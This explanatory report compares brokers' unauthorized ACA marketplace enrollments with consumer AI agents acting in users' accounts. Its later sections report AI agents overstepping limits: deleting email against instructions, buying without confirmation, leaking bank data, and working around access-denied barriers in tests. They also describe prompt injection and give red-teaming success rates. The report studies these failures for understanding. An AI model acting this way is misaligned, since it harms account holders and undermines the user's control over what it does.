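# Unauthorized Affordable Care Act enrollments and their lessons for AI agents acting on user accounts

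## Background: acting in someone else's account

In American health insurance, unauthorized enrollment means signing a person up for a health plan, or moving them to a different one, without their consent. Some insurance brokers have done this through the federal marketplace, the health insurance exchange behind HealthCare.gov. They needed only a valid login meant for helping customers. In *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that confirmed consumer complaints more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

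Consumers can now make a similar arrangement with an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as filling in forms or buying things, in accounts the user has given it access to. Brokers and AI agents are both delegates, meaning that they act in an account that belongs to someone else, and the account holder bears the consequences. The account service, which may be the marketplace, a bank or a shop, carries out the delegate's requests much as it would the account holder's own. Auditors and courts have had years to work out how this went wrong in the marketplace, whereas two of the most prominent consumer AI agents came out only in September 2026.

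### The federal marketplace and its customers

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created marketplaces where people compare and buy private health plans. Typical buyers are self-employed, unemployed, or working for an employer that offers no plan. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, which served 30 states for 2026 coverage. The other 20 states and the District of Columbia run their own. In its *Marketplace 2026 Open Enrollment Period Report*, CMS counted 23.0 million sign-ups nationwide, 15.8 million of them in the HealthCare.gov states. By February 2026, about 19.2 million people had coverage. The sign-up figure includes buyers who never pay a first premium.

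People normally choose or change plans during open enrollment, once a year. For 2027 coverage on HealthCare.gov, it runs from November 1, 2026 to January 15, 2027, according to CMS's *Plan Year 2027 Marketplace Plans and Prices Fact Sheet*. At other times, a person needs a special enrollment period, which follows an event such as the birth of a child or a change in income that affects the subsidy. For several years, people with incomes between 100 and 150 percent of the federal poverty level could also enroll in any month, which gave brokers a large group of low-income customers to sign up year-round. CMS has since ended that option.

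### How a premium reaches zero

Most marketplace customers have historically qualified for a premium tax credit. The applicant estimates the household's income for the coming year, and the marketplace calculates the credit from that estimate and the price of plans. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) then pays this advance tax credit directly to the insurer, so the account holder never handles the money. On the next tax return, the account holder compares the credit paid with the credit that the year's actual income justified.

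*Fraud in Marketplace Enrollment and Eligibility* (Pestaina, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the health policy organization KFF, gives the example of Carla, a rideshare driver in Florida who expected to earn $27,000 in 2024. Her insurer received $3,136 in advance tax credit. She worked more than planned and earned $37,650, which entitled her to only $2,089, so the IRS had overpaid by $1,047. A cap for people on lower incomes limited her repayment to $950, but Congress has since abolished the caps. Carla's estimate was honest, but the account holder also owes the repayment if a broker invents the income figure.

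The credit can also cover the entire premium. The original law set the credit so that even the poorest marketplace customers would pay about 2 percent of their income for a benchmark plan, the mid-priced plan used to calculate the credit. For a single person at the 2025 poverty line of $15,060, that comes to $301 a year, or about $25 a month. In 2021 Congress temporarily cut that share to zero for people with incomes up to 150 percent of the poverty line ($22,590 for a single person), and it later extended the cut through 2025.

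People tend to question a bill for insurance they never bought, even if it is only $25 a month. A plan with no monthly premium produces no bill and no charge on a bank statement. The IRS pays the insurer, the insurer pays the broker, and the person named on the policy does not have to do anything. Some people learned of their plan from a tax notice.

It is hard to establish how many policyholders are in that position. *ACA Exchange Enrollment in 2026*, an HHS brief by Nelson, Malani and colleagues, looks for signs of them in insurance claims. In 2024, 40 percent of people in the zero-premium plans for the lowest income group made no claim all year, while in plans with even a modest premium the share mostly stayed under 25 percent. The brief also looks at people whom the marketplace had automatically moved from a free plan to one with a premium. About 18 percent of them used to lose coverage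 for not paying, but since 2024 around half have.

Unknowing enrollment would produce both patterns. They would also appear if many healthy people accepted free insurance and dropped it once it cost something. The HHS team lists this among its explanations for the missed payments. The brief also comes from an administration that was arguing for stricter eligibility rules. For both reasons, it is better evidence that unknowing enrollment happens than of how common it is.

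The larger credits expired at the end of 2025, and KFF's *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period* (2026) lists higher premium payments among the results. Higher payments make silent enrollment harder but still possible. In July 2026, GAO still described customers whose credit covers the full premium, which can happen when someone picks a plan cheaper than the benchmark. The abuse also predates the 2021 subsidies. Pestaina and colleagues cite a federal indictment alleging improper enrollments in fully subsidized plans from 2018 onward.

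### What brokers do and how they earn

Insurance agents may work for a single insurer and brokers may represent several, but they do the same job on the marketplace, so this report calls both "brokers." Brokers need a license from each state where they sell. To work on the federal marketplace, they must also prove their identity, take annual training and sign agreements with CMS, which checks their licenses against a national database at registration and every week afterwards. About 96,000 brokers were registered in January 2026. GAO judged these checks sound, but they only establish that someone is a licensed broker, not that a particular customer hired them.

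Customers pay nothing for a broker's help. The insurer pays a commission to the broker of record, the one named on the enrollment. Nelson and colleagues put the rate at $5 to $30 per member per month. For a broker with 1,000 enrollees who stay covered all year, that works out as follows:

- at $5: 1,000 × 12 × $5 = $60,000
- at $30: 1,000 × 12 × $30 = $360,000

The rate applies to each member, so a family of four counts four times. The broker keeps earning the commission for as long as the enrollment lasts and the broker's name stays on it, even without doing further work. A dishonest broker can therefore gain a new commission by enrolling an uninsured person, or take a colleague's commission by switching an insured person to another plan. Losing commissions this way led some brokers to join customers in a 2024 lawsuit over the practice. A switched customer may lose a doctor or face a new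 deductible.

Marketplaces also fund advisers called navigators, who help people enroll and may not take payment for selling plans. Brokers handle far more enrollments. They assisted with 55 percent of active plan selections on HealthCare.gov for 2021 and 78 percent for 2024, according to Pestaina and colleagues. "Active" excludes the one in five enrollments that the marketplace renewed automatically, and nobody knows how many of those customers ever had a broker. For 2026, CMS's *Health Insurance Exchanges 2026 Open Enrollment Report* puts the brokers' share at 76 percent. Appleby (2026) reported in *Shopping for an ACA Plan This Year?* that shoppers for 2027 coverage face fewer brokers and additional identity checks.

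### Two routes to the same enrollment

A customer with a broker can enroll in a plan in two main ways. On HealthCare.gov, the broker explains the options, perhaps over the phone, and the customer usually fills in the application, picks the plan and submits everything from their own account.

The other route is through an EDE platform, a private website that CMS has approved for "enhanced direct enrollment." The company that runs the platform hosts its own version of the government application and sends the answers to the marketplace through a software connection. Customers can use these sites on their own, but when a broker is involved, the broker usually completes every step for them. Most federal marketplace enrollments now happen this way.

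Under the older system, called "direct enrollment," a person could start on a private site but had to go to HealthCare.gov to fill out the eligibility application before returning to choose a plan. CMS opened the enhanced version in 2018, which let people apply without leaving the private site, and planned to retire the older one entirely by November 1, 2026.

Removing the detour made enrollment more convenient, particularly for people who find a long government form difficult. It also took a government page out of the middle of the transaction, and that page may have had some value. On an EDE platform, a broker with a willing customer on the phone and a broker working through a purchased list of names can send the marketplace exactly the same data. The marketplace can tell them apart only if it has a separate way to hear from the customer.

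### How AI agents get into accounts

OpenAI launched its AI agents, called Dots, in September 2026. They run inside ChatGPT and keep working after the user closes the app. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user has opened to it. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to subscribers who pay $20. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, each Dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI suggests household jobs such as catching an increase in an internet bill, or noticing that a recently bought television has dropped in price by $300 and starting a refund request once the user approves.

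Meta's rival product, Muse, appeared the same month. It can fill out forms, book travel, send email and negotiate a lower bill, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Users choose which apps to connect and whether Muse may send email or only read it.

These products enter accounts in a few different ways. The crudest is to share a password. Companies have made this safer by keeping the password out of the AI agent's view. The password manager 1Password advertises a service in which the AI agent requests a login and the user approves or refuses it, without the agent ever seeing the password. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots can sign in to websites with this service or with ChatGPT's own password manager. Hiding the password helps protect it from theft but doesn't limit what the AI agent can do after logging in.

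A logged-in browser has much the same weakness. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes an AI agent that works in a remote browser and pauses at login screens so that the user can take over and type the password. The user then hands back the browser, still logged in, and the website will normally treat whatever happens there next as the user's doing. OpenAI advises users to consider how sensitive a site is before logging in, and to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything."

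Access tokens allow finer control. The usual standard is OAuth 2.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2012 and which lies behind most "connect your account" buttons. Suppose a user wants an AI agent to read her mail:

1. The AI agent's software sends her browser to the mail provider's own site, with a list of the permissions it needs.
2. She logs in there, so that only the provider receives her password, and the provider shows her the list.
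3. If she agrees, the provider sends her browser back with a short-lived code.
4. The company that runs the AI agent exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that works as a credential in place of the password.
5. The software attaches the token to every later request, and the provider checks each time that the token is still valid and covers the request.

A token's scope is the list of things it permits. If the scope covers only reading, the provider will refuse an attempt to send. Tokens usually expire, and the user can cancel one without changing her password. Such limits can be quite specific. When users connect a bank account to ChatGPT, the software can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or control the account, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT*.

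Tokens also identify the delegate, so the mail provider can tell which company's software made the request. The marketplace had the same advantage over password sharing. Brokers on an EDE platform use their own logins, so CMS can see which broker is acting, unless brokers lend their logins to other people, as some seem to have done.

### Permission to enter and permission to act

A scope that permits sending email covers every message to every recipient, and the token does not record whether the user wanted a particular message sent. Access authorization, meaning standing permission for a delegate to open an account and work in it, is therefore separate from action consent, the account holder's agreement to one specific act. For example, someone who gives a broker access to look up her current coverage has not agreed to a new plan.

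Federal rules partly reflect the difference. A broker must obtain and document the customer's consent before collecting personal information, completing an application, or enrolling the customer in a plan. The broker needs new consent for later changes unless the original consent covered them. A broadly worded agreement at the first meeting can therefore count as consent to changes the customer has not yet heard of.

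AI products can similarly blur the line between consent to one action and standing permission. In *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes an approval card that may appear before the software acts in a connected account. Clicking "Allow once" gives action consent. Clicking "Always allow," where the card offers it, gives standing permission for supported actions, which can then go ahead without another prompt. Purchases get stricter treatment. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for each one.

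The main roles in the marketplace and in AI products correspond closely enough to compare, but they differ in some ways. A broker earns a commission on the enrollment, while an AI agent has no such stake, although the company that runs it may have commercial interests in what users buy. Users normally give an AI agent access by connecting an account, whereas at the time of GAO's audit any registered broker could open a stranger's marketplace record by attesting, often by ticking a box, that the stranger had consented.

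| Role | Federal marketplace | Consumer AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | The person applying for or holding coverage | The user who connects an account |
| Delegate | The broker | The AI agent, such as a Dot or Muse |
| Intermediary | The EDE platform | The company running the AI agent, sometimes with a password manager |
| Account service | The marketplace, run by CMS | The email provider, bank or shop |

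## How unauthorized enrollments were made, and on what scale

Brokers have misused the federal marketplace by enrolling people who never asked for coverage, moving insured people to different plans, and making themselves broker of record on other brokers' enrollments. These acts often overlap, but they harm different people and leave different traces.

A new enrollment creates a marketplace policy for someone who didn't have one. That person may be uninsured or have coverage from an employer or Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. If the person doesn't qualify for a tax credit, the broker has to falsify or leave out information, usually about income or other insurance.

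An unauthorized plan switch replaces the coverage a person chose, and it can delay treatment while the patient sorts it out. In KFF Health News' early 2024 investigation, *ACA Plans Are Being Switched Without Enrollees' OK*, Fort Worth broker Leslie Shields described surgeries that could not go ahead.

A change of broker of record can redirect the commission without changing the plan. The enrollee may notice nothing, while the broker she knows loses the income from her policy. Most plan switches also change the broker, so a person with an unwanted plan often doesn't know whom to call.

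Rival brokers sometimes switched the same client back and forth within minutes. The insurer Ambetter Health had announced that whoever was broker of record at midnight on December 31, 2023 would keep the policy for all of 2024. Adam Bercowicz, a broker in Fort Lauderdale, spent that evening with his staff watching their client lists. He told KFF Health News that if he saw a client disappear at 11:57, he put himself back as broker, and by 11:58 someone had switched the client again. Bercowicz and his rivals used the same function to make these changes, apparently without hearing from the client.

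### One case from start to finish

Suppose that in early 2024 a dishonest broker wanted the commission on a woman in Texas who already had a marketplace plan. The broker needed her name, date of birth and state, which might come from a purchased list or social media. The broker logged in to an EDE platform with valid credentials, typed these details into a search tool and attested that she had consented. Nobody checked with her before the platform displayed her record. According to GAO, such a record includes the household's contact details, employment and income, and the last four digits of each enrollee's Social Security number.

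The broker then chose a different plan and submitted the change with a National Producer Number, which insurers use to identify the broker or agency to pay. The broker could also raise or lower her stated income until the premium came to zero, and replace her phone number or email address. The marketplace sent the broker's identity to the new insurer, which began paying a monthly commission, while the government covered the premium through the tax credit.

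Any notice from CMS would now go to the contact details on file. In enrollment data for plan year 2024, GAO found the same phone number or email address on many different people's applications. Some looked like dummy entries, and others seemed to belong to a broker. The woman would probably learn of the switch when a doctor's office turned her away or the IRS wrote to her at tax time, after the broker had collected months of commissions. CMS made such switches harder in July 2024, when it began blocking changes by brokers not already associated with an enrollment unless the consumer joined a phone call.

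### What it cost the people enrolled

Michael Debriae, a restaurant server in Charlotte, North Carolina, canceled his marketplace plan in early 2023 because he could get insurance through his job. Two months later, a Florida broker he had never spoken to enrolled him in a new one. He found out in June, when his usual pharmacy could not fill a 90-day prescription. He called the broker's office and learned that the broker no longer worked there.

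Debriae complained to the marketplace and canceled the plan, but by then the government had paid the insurer $2,445 in tax credits on his behalf, covering March to July. He was not entitled to the credits because he had insurance through work, and KFF Health News reported that he still owed the IRS part of the money after canceling.

People enrolled without their knowledge can lose free benefits, which can cost them more than a tax bill. A medical provider in Florida complained to a brokerage about several homeless patients, all with opioid addiction, who had received cash to sign up for marketplace plans. The provider wrote that all of them "were unaware they had insurance" until the clinic tried to get their medication through a county hospital's program for uninsured patients. Because they were insured on paper, they now faced charges of more than $500 a month. Prosecutors used the complaint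 at the trial of the brokerage's president, and it appears in the IRS's *National partnership of insurance brokers and its former subsidiary agree to pay* (2026).

### Two counts of the problem

The most cited figures are counts of consumer complaints that CMS confirmed as unauthorized enrollments or plan switches. GAO separately looked for suspicious changes in enrollment records. Seto Bagdoyan, a director of audits at GAO, presented the preliminary results to a House committee in December 2025.

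| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed consumer complaints, by calendar year | 66,548 | 258,424 | 299,604 |
| Applications with likely unauthorized changes, by plan year | at least 30,000 | at least 160,000 | not covered |

The first row includes a complaint only if a person discovers the enrollment and reports it to the marketplace, and CMS then confirms it. Bagdoyan (2025) noted in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* that CMS received about 275,000 complaints between January and August 2024, roughly two-thirds of them about new enrollments. That eight-month total is larger than the confirmed total for the full year.

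The confirmed total also leaves out complaints from brokers, insurers and state regulators. It has no category for a change of broker that didn't change the plan. It also omits people who never learn they have a policy, and a policy was easy to miss if it had no premium.

Complaint counts also depend on where people complain, and a state's figures alone can make the problem look negligible. In early 2024, brokers considered Georgia one of the worst states for plan switching, yet its insurance department had received about 30 complaints that year and none the year before. A single federal marketplace worker told KFF Health News of handling more than 1,200 complaints over roughly the same period.

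For the second measure, GAO's analysts counted an application as suspicious if at least three different brokers, identified by their producer numbers, had submitted changes to it for the same coverage start date. Changes from three brokers are harder to explain innocently than a single switch, which might happen because a customer chose a new broker or a retiring broker sold a client list to a colleague. In one anonymized case, a person had coverage in March 2023 and several brokers then submitted changes for April, some on the same day or within the same hour, even though only one change could take effect for a given month.

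The 160,000 applications were 1.5 percent of those the analysts considered relevant, which implies a total of about 10.7 million. For 2023 the share was 0.4 percent. Bagdoyan described both counts as minimums because the test misses many cases, including a single broker who quietly switches a client and two brokers who repeatedly take a client from each other. The analysis also covered only changes made through EDE platforms, on applications with one subscriber.

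Some of the 160,000 may be false alarms. CMS lets brokers enter a producer number other than their own, such as their agency's, so three numbers don't always mean three people. GAO also had no way to ask the enrollees whether they had agreed, so it called the changes "likely" unauthorized.

Despite these flaws, the two measures show similar growth from 2023 to 2024. Confirmed complaints rose 3.9-fold, and the share of suspicious applications rose 3.75-fold. Press coverage and a lawsuit might have led more people to complain even if abuse had not increased, but publicity could not have affected the enrollment records in that way, so most of the increase was probably real.

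The 16 percent rise in complaints in 2025 came after CMS had introduced new restrictions, but it is harder to interpret because a complaint may concern coverage from an earlier plan year. If someone learned from a tax notice in spring 2025 about a policy opened in 2024, their complaint would count toward 2025. The two rows also overlap by an unknown amount, so their sum would not be meaningful.

### How GAO audited the controls

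GAO's July 2026 audit, which Senator Bill Cassidy requested as chair of the Senate health committee, examined whether CMS's controls could prevent brokers from acting without consent. Over 18 months, auditors read CMS's policies, interviewed its officials, and compared its practice with federal regulations, general standards for internal control, and CMS's 2018 fraud risk assessment.

About five years before complaints surged, CMS had concluded in that assessment that the greatest risk to the federal marketplace was brokers stealing people's personal information to enroll them without their knowledge.

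The auditors also interviewed 14 organizations, including researchers, companies that run EDE platforms, and groups representing brokers, state regulators, consumers and navigators. Nine raised concerns that consumers had not known about changes because nobody notified them at the time. The sample was small and GAO did not choose it to be representative, so the interviews are better evidence of how the abuse worked than of how often it happened.

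For comparison, GAO examined the state-run marketplaces in California, Georgia and New Mexico, chosen to vary in enrollment and marketplace age. All three had stricter controls than CMS. Officials in two of the states, along with five of the organizations, said unauthorized enrollment was not a significant issue in state marketplaces. GAO presents the three as illustrations and notes that other differences between states might explain the lower level of abuse.

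The audit's strongest evidence is about what the federal system allowed. CMS officials themselves described many of the gaps, and HHS accepted both of GAO's recommendations. The audit offers much less evidence for estimating how many unauthorized enrollments any particular control would have prevented.

### Commissions, leads and cash-card advertisements

Jonathan Kanfer, a broker in West Palm Beach, told KFF Health News that commissions are roughly $20 to $25 a month per enrollee and that his agency had lost 700 clients to switching. At those rates, those clients would generate $168,000 to $210,000 a year in commissions.

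A broker who wants to take clients first needs their names. Companies legally sell "leads," the contact details of people who might buy insurance. Kanfer suspected that lists were circulating among brokers willing to break the rules. A telemarketer had recently offered him marketplace leads and said, "You don't even have to speak with the people." Kanfer and the other brokers who described the practice were losing money to it, so they had a reason to stress how common it was.

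Many leads came from advertisements that said little about insurance. They promised free "subsidies" of up to $6,400 and implied that the money would help with rent, groceries or gas. The subsidy was the ordinary tax credit, which goes to the insurer. Someone who responded might think they were claiming a cash card, while a broker treated the response as interest in a health plan. In late 2023, Ambetter warned brokers about a jump in complaints from misleading advertisements and told them not to collect consent through online forms or social media.

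GAO found one of these advertisements during undercover tests in 2024. An investigator posing as a customer clicked on an offer of a monthly cash subsidy and reached a broker. According to Bagdoyan, the broker said he was not familiar with the advertisement and that the money would pay for premiums. The people who make the false promise may therefore work for a different business than the broker, and the broker may be honest. CMS has since adopted rules against advertising "$0" plans and offering cash incentives, as it explains in *Executives Sentenced in $233 Million ACA Marketplace Fraud Scheme*.

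### The suit against Enhance Health and others

A civil lawsuit filed in Florida in April 2024 contains the most detailed account of how a large sales operation might have combined these elements. Consumers and two insurance agencies that said they had lost commissions sued the brokerages Enhance Health and TrueCoverage, along with several other defendants, under a federal racketeering law.

The final version of the complaint, *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (Turner, Foreman and colleagues, 2025), focuses on TrueCoverage, whose affiliate Speridian Technologies created two EDE platforms. It alleges that the defendants compared plain insurance advertisements with "dirty" ones promising cash. The dirty ones brought in more callers, and more of those callers ended up enrolled. Staff allegedly learned not to mention the cash card, to be vague if a caller did, and to complete an enrollment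 within ten minutes.

According to the complaint, TrueCoverage also trained staff to steer callers toward stating an income that would qualify them for a free plan. If a household earned too much, staff left some family members' income off the application. The plaintiffs say one of them, Tiesha Foreman of Georgia, incurred a tax penalty as a result. Even if callers declined to enroll, the brokerage could use personal information from the call to find their record and replace the broker on it.

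A former worker at an agency in TrueCoverage's network described an internal "Tango Team" that changed the broker of record for 875 consumers in May 2024. Another said the agency gave her a list of consumers to enroll and told her that if any didn't qualify for a free plan, she should change their reported incomes without speaking to them. The plaintiffs argued that the zero premium helped the agency avoid detection.

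These allegations never went to trial. Enhance Health, Bain Capital Insurance Fund and two other defendants settled with the plaintiffs, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order Requiring Joint Status Report* (2025). In May 2025 the judge dismissed claims "without prejudice," which leaves the plaintiffs free to sue again, and only the claims against TrueCoverage and its associates remained pending. The plaintiffs filed the complaint described above on May 21. Nine days later, after the two sides agreed to drop the remaining claims, the court issued its *Order on Stipulation of Dismissal of Defendants* (2025). The complaint is one side's account, though it draws on interviews with dozens of witnesses and fits what brokers told reporters.

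### The Lloyd and Strong case

Prosecutors proved that Cory Lloyd, president of a Florida insurance brokerage, and Steven Strong, who ran a marketing company in Texas, carried out a large scheme. It lasted from about August 2018 to September 2022, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Cory Lloyd et al*. An insurance company paid Lloyd commissions for enrollments, and Lloyd paid Strong for referrals.

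Strong's "street marketers" approached people who were homeless, unemployed, or living with addiction or mental illness. The marketers sometimes paid people $5 to $10 to sign up, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Insurance Agency VP Sentenced to 3 Years in Massive ACA Fraud* (2026). They also coached people on how to answer the application questions and supplied addresses and Social Security numbers that did not match the applicants.

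The income question was the main obstacle. A tax credit generally requires an income of at least 100 percent of the federal poverty level, and many of these people had no income. The Justice Department's *President of Insurance Brokerage Firm and CEO of Marketing Company Convicted* describes sales scripts that persuaded them to say they would try to earn the minimum. An income just above that minimum qualified them for the largest subsidy and a free plan.

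Lloyd and Strong also found a way to enroll people in marketplace plans at any time of year. They submitted Medicaid applications designed to fail, because a denial opened a special enrollment period. The brokerage could then use the denial letter to enroll the person. Some of the people enrolled lost their existing Medicaid or other coverage, which put them at risk of losing treatment for opioid addiction, mental illness or serious infections.

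The defendants sought more than $233 million in subsidies through the scheme, and the government paid at least $180 million. That money went to insurers, while the defendants' companies received millions of dollars in commissions. In November 2025, a jury convicted both men of wire fraud and conspiracy, and also convicted Strong of money laundering. In February 2026, the judge sentenced each to 20 years in prison and ordered them to pay $180.6 million in restitution, according to the IRS's *President of insurance brokerage firm and CEO of marketing company sentenced* (2026). Both appealed the following month.

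Dafud Iza, a vice president at the brokerage, had pleaded guilty and been sentenced to 35 months in prison. In April 2026 the brokerage, AP of South Florida, agreed to plead guilty and pay $27.6 million. Its former parent company, AssuredPartners, agreed to pay $107 million to settle a related civil case that a whistleblower had started. AP of South Florida had bought the business from Lloyd's earlier company in February 2021 and made him president. Prosecutors faulted the buyer for failing to examine the business it was buying, and the fraud continued for about 18 months after the purchase.

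Many of the people in this case had agreed to something, even if they did not understand it. CMS writes that some were "misled or unknowingly enrolled," so others may have taken the money and signed. Asking consumers to approve each enrollment might have exposed the applications they did not know about. It would have worked less well on the rest, since a marketer who can pay someone $10 to sign up can also ask that person to read out a one-time passcode sent to their phone. The scheme ended before the surge in complaints, so the verdict is firm evidence of what commissions can motivate but weak evidence about the wave of plan switching in 2023 and 2024.

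### Invented customers in Missouri

In December 2026, federal officials announced charges against 31 people in an even larger alleged scheme. A grand jury in Kansas City, Missouri, had indicted them on November 19. Prosecutors say the defendants used stolen identities to get broker licenses in Missouri, sometimes taking the licensing exam in disguise, and then sold policies across the country. The Associated Press' *Obamacare fraud scheme helped some foreign nationals buy Ferraris and racehorses* (2026) reported that most of the supposed customers do not exist.

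If the allegations are true, CMS's weekly license checks would have offered little protection, because the licenses were real even though the people behind them were false. IANS's *US details alleged $730 million health insurance fraud* (2026) reports at least 536,000 alleged customers on about 144,800 policies. Even an operation of this size might add almost nothing to the complaint totals, because invented customers don't miss prescriptions or open tax notices that would lead them to complain.

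The government paid insurers about $730 million in premiums for these policies, and the defendants allegedly earned at least $9 million in commissions. The charges include wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. By the time of the announcement, authorities had arrested 16 of the 31 defendants, and the case had not gone to trial.

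## How AI agents come to act without the user's authority

The brokers who cheated did so for commissions, which an AI agent does not earn, so the marketplace's history may be a poor guide to how an AI agent will behave.

People may profit when an AI agent acts without authority, much as brokers did from unauthorized enrollments. An outsider can plant text that redirects the agent, a dishonest user can point it at other people's accounts, and the company that runs it can take money from sellers. An agent can also exceed its instructions without anyone gaining from it.

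Training AI agents to finish tasks can even give them something like a motive, and some keep going when they should stop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in simulated workplaces that begins just after the model meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered Dots at launch, did so in 19 percent. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI ran the test without the outer safeguards that would probably have stopped many of these attempts.

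A broker who profits from a weak check has a reason to exploit it with every name he can buy, but an AI agent that misreads an instruction has no such motive, and its developer wants to correct the mistake. The unauthorized enrollments are therefore weak evidence of how often AI agents will act without authority. They are better evidence about controls, because if a record opens for any broker who ticks a box, it opens just as easily for one who has made an honest mistake.

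### Instructions misread or overextended

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but in her real inbox, which was much larger, OpenClaw started deleting messages. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) suggests that the software lost her instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

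AI agents make similar mistakes when shopping. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) reports that one woman wanted an agent to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent skipped the usual confirmation step and bought one with her refund.

An AI agent can also overstep by using or revealing information. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) calls this "data overreach" and gives the example of reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget. In October 2026, an AI agent called Grok Bot exposed a chief executive's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Ancell reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (2026) that several AI agents had been sharing one cloud computer. Landymore mentions in *AI Agent Can’t Explain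 Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (2026) a man who said that Muse gave his address to strangers on Facebook and sent them to his home.

Banks have begun to see the problem too. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that AI agents the banks had never vetted were accessing US accounts, and that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among those trying to contain the risk. According to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026), customers had generally supplied the logins themselves, but some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions. TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* noted that there was no confirmed widespread emptying of savings accounts.

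Such stories reach the news because they are alarming or funny, so they cannot show how often AI agents exceed their authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 simulated tasks in areas such as office work, shopping and finance. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but has not authorized it to post there. The agent could complete every task without overstepping, but nothing technically stopped it from exceeding its authority.

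The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They ran each of 286 tasks once with every combination of model, reasoning effort (low or high) and supporting software (three kinds), for a total of 6,864 runs. The AI agents went beyond their authority in 19.2 percent of runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

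Most of the oversteps happened in runs that otherwise succeeded. The AI agent completed its task in 6,327 runs and overstepped in 1,209 of them, or 19.1 percent. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed these oversteps.

The paper concludes that someone who delegates five tasks to an agent can expect it to exceed their authorization in one of them. That overstates the risk in everyday use, because the researchers based their tasks on known failures and built some pressure to overstep into each one. But they counted only violations they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others.

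AI agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. This may be because asking prevents mistakes, or because AI agents ask more often in tasks where the limit is easy to recognize. Users rarely spell out what is off-limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes, so an AI agent usually has to infer it.

Newer models seem to be better at staying within the user's authority. OpenAI tested its models in simulated email, web browsing and sales software, with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It ran the tests with and without the "confirmation policy" its agents receive by default, a set of instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval.

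| Share of tests with the outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. The newer GPT-6 Astra did slightly better without the policy than Sol did with it, so its training seems to have made a real difference. But OpenAI was testing its own products, and the published table does not give the number of runs. OpenAI also lists "evaluation awareness" as a limitation, meaning that a model may recognize a test and behave differently in ordinary use.

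Few of the broker cases involve an honest misreading of this kind. The closest example is the broker in GAO's undercover test, who apparently did not know that an advertisement had promised his caller cash.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that an AI agent treats as an instruction even though the user never gave that instruction. For example, an agent that sorts email might open a message containing instructions to forward private documents to a stranger. The stranger does not need the user's password, because the agent is already logged in.

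Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, a term the software architect Norm Hardy introduced in 1988. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also tell the compiler which file to write debugging output to. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the system checked only the compiler's permission.

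The compiler had real authority and used it for someone who had none. Prompt injection makes the user's AI agent do the same. Yue's deleted email does not fit this pattern, because no second person was directing OpenClaw.

Dishonest brokers were not confused deputies either, since they knew what they were doing. The description fits the EDE platforms better, because they used their own access to open strangers' records for brokers who had no right to see them. The brokers played the same role as the customer who named the billing file.

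Published success rates for prompt injection go out of date quickly. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate AI agents that were writing code, operating a computer or using other software tools. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 percent of attempts, against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives success rates from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now older models.

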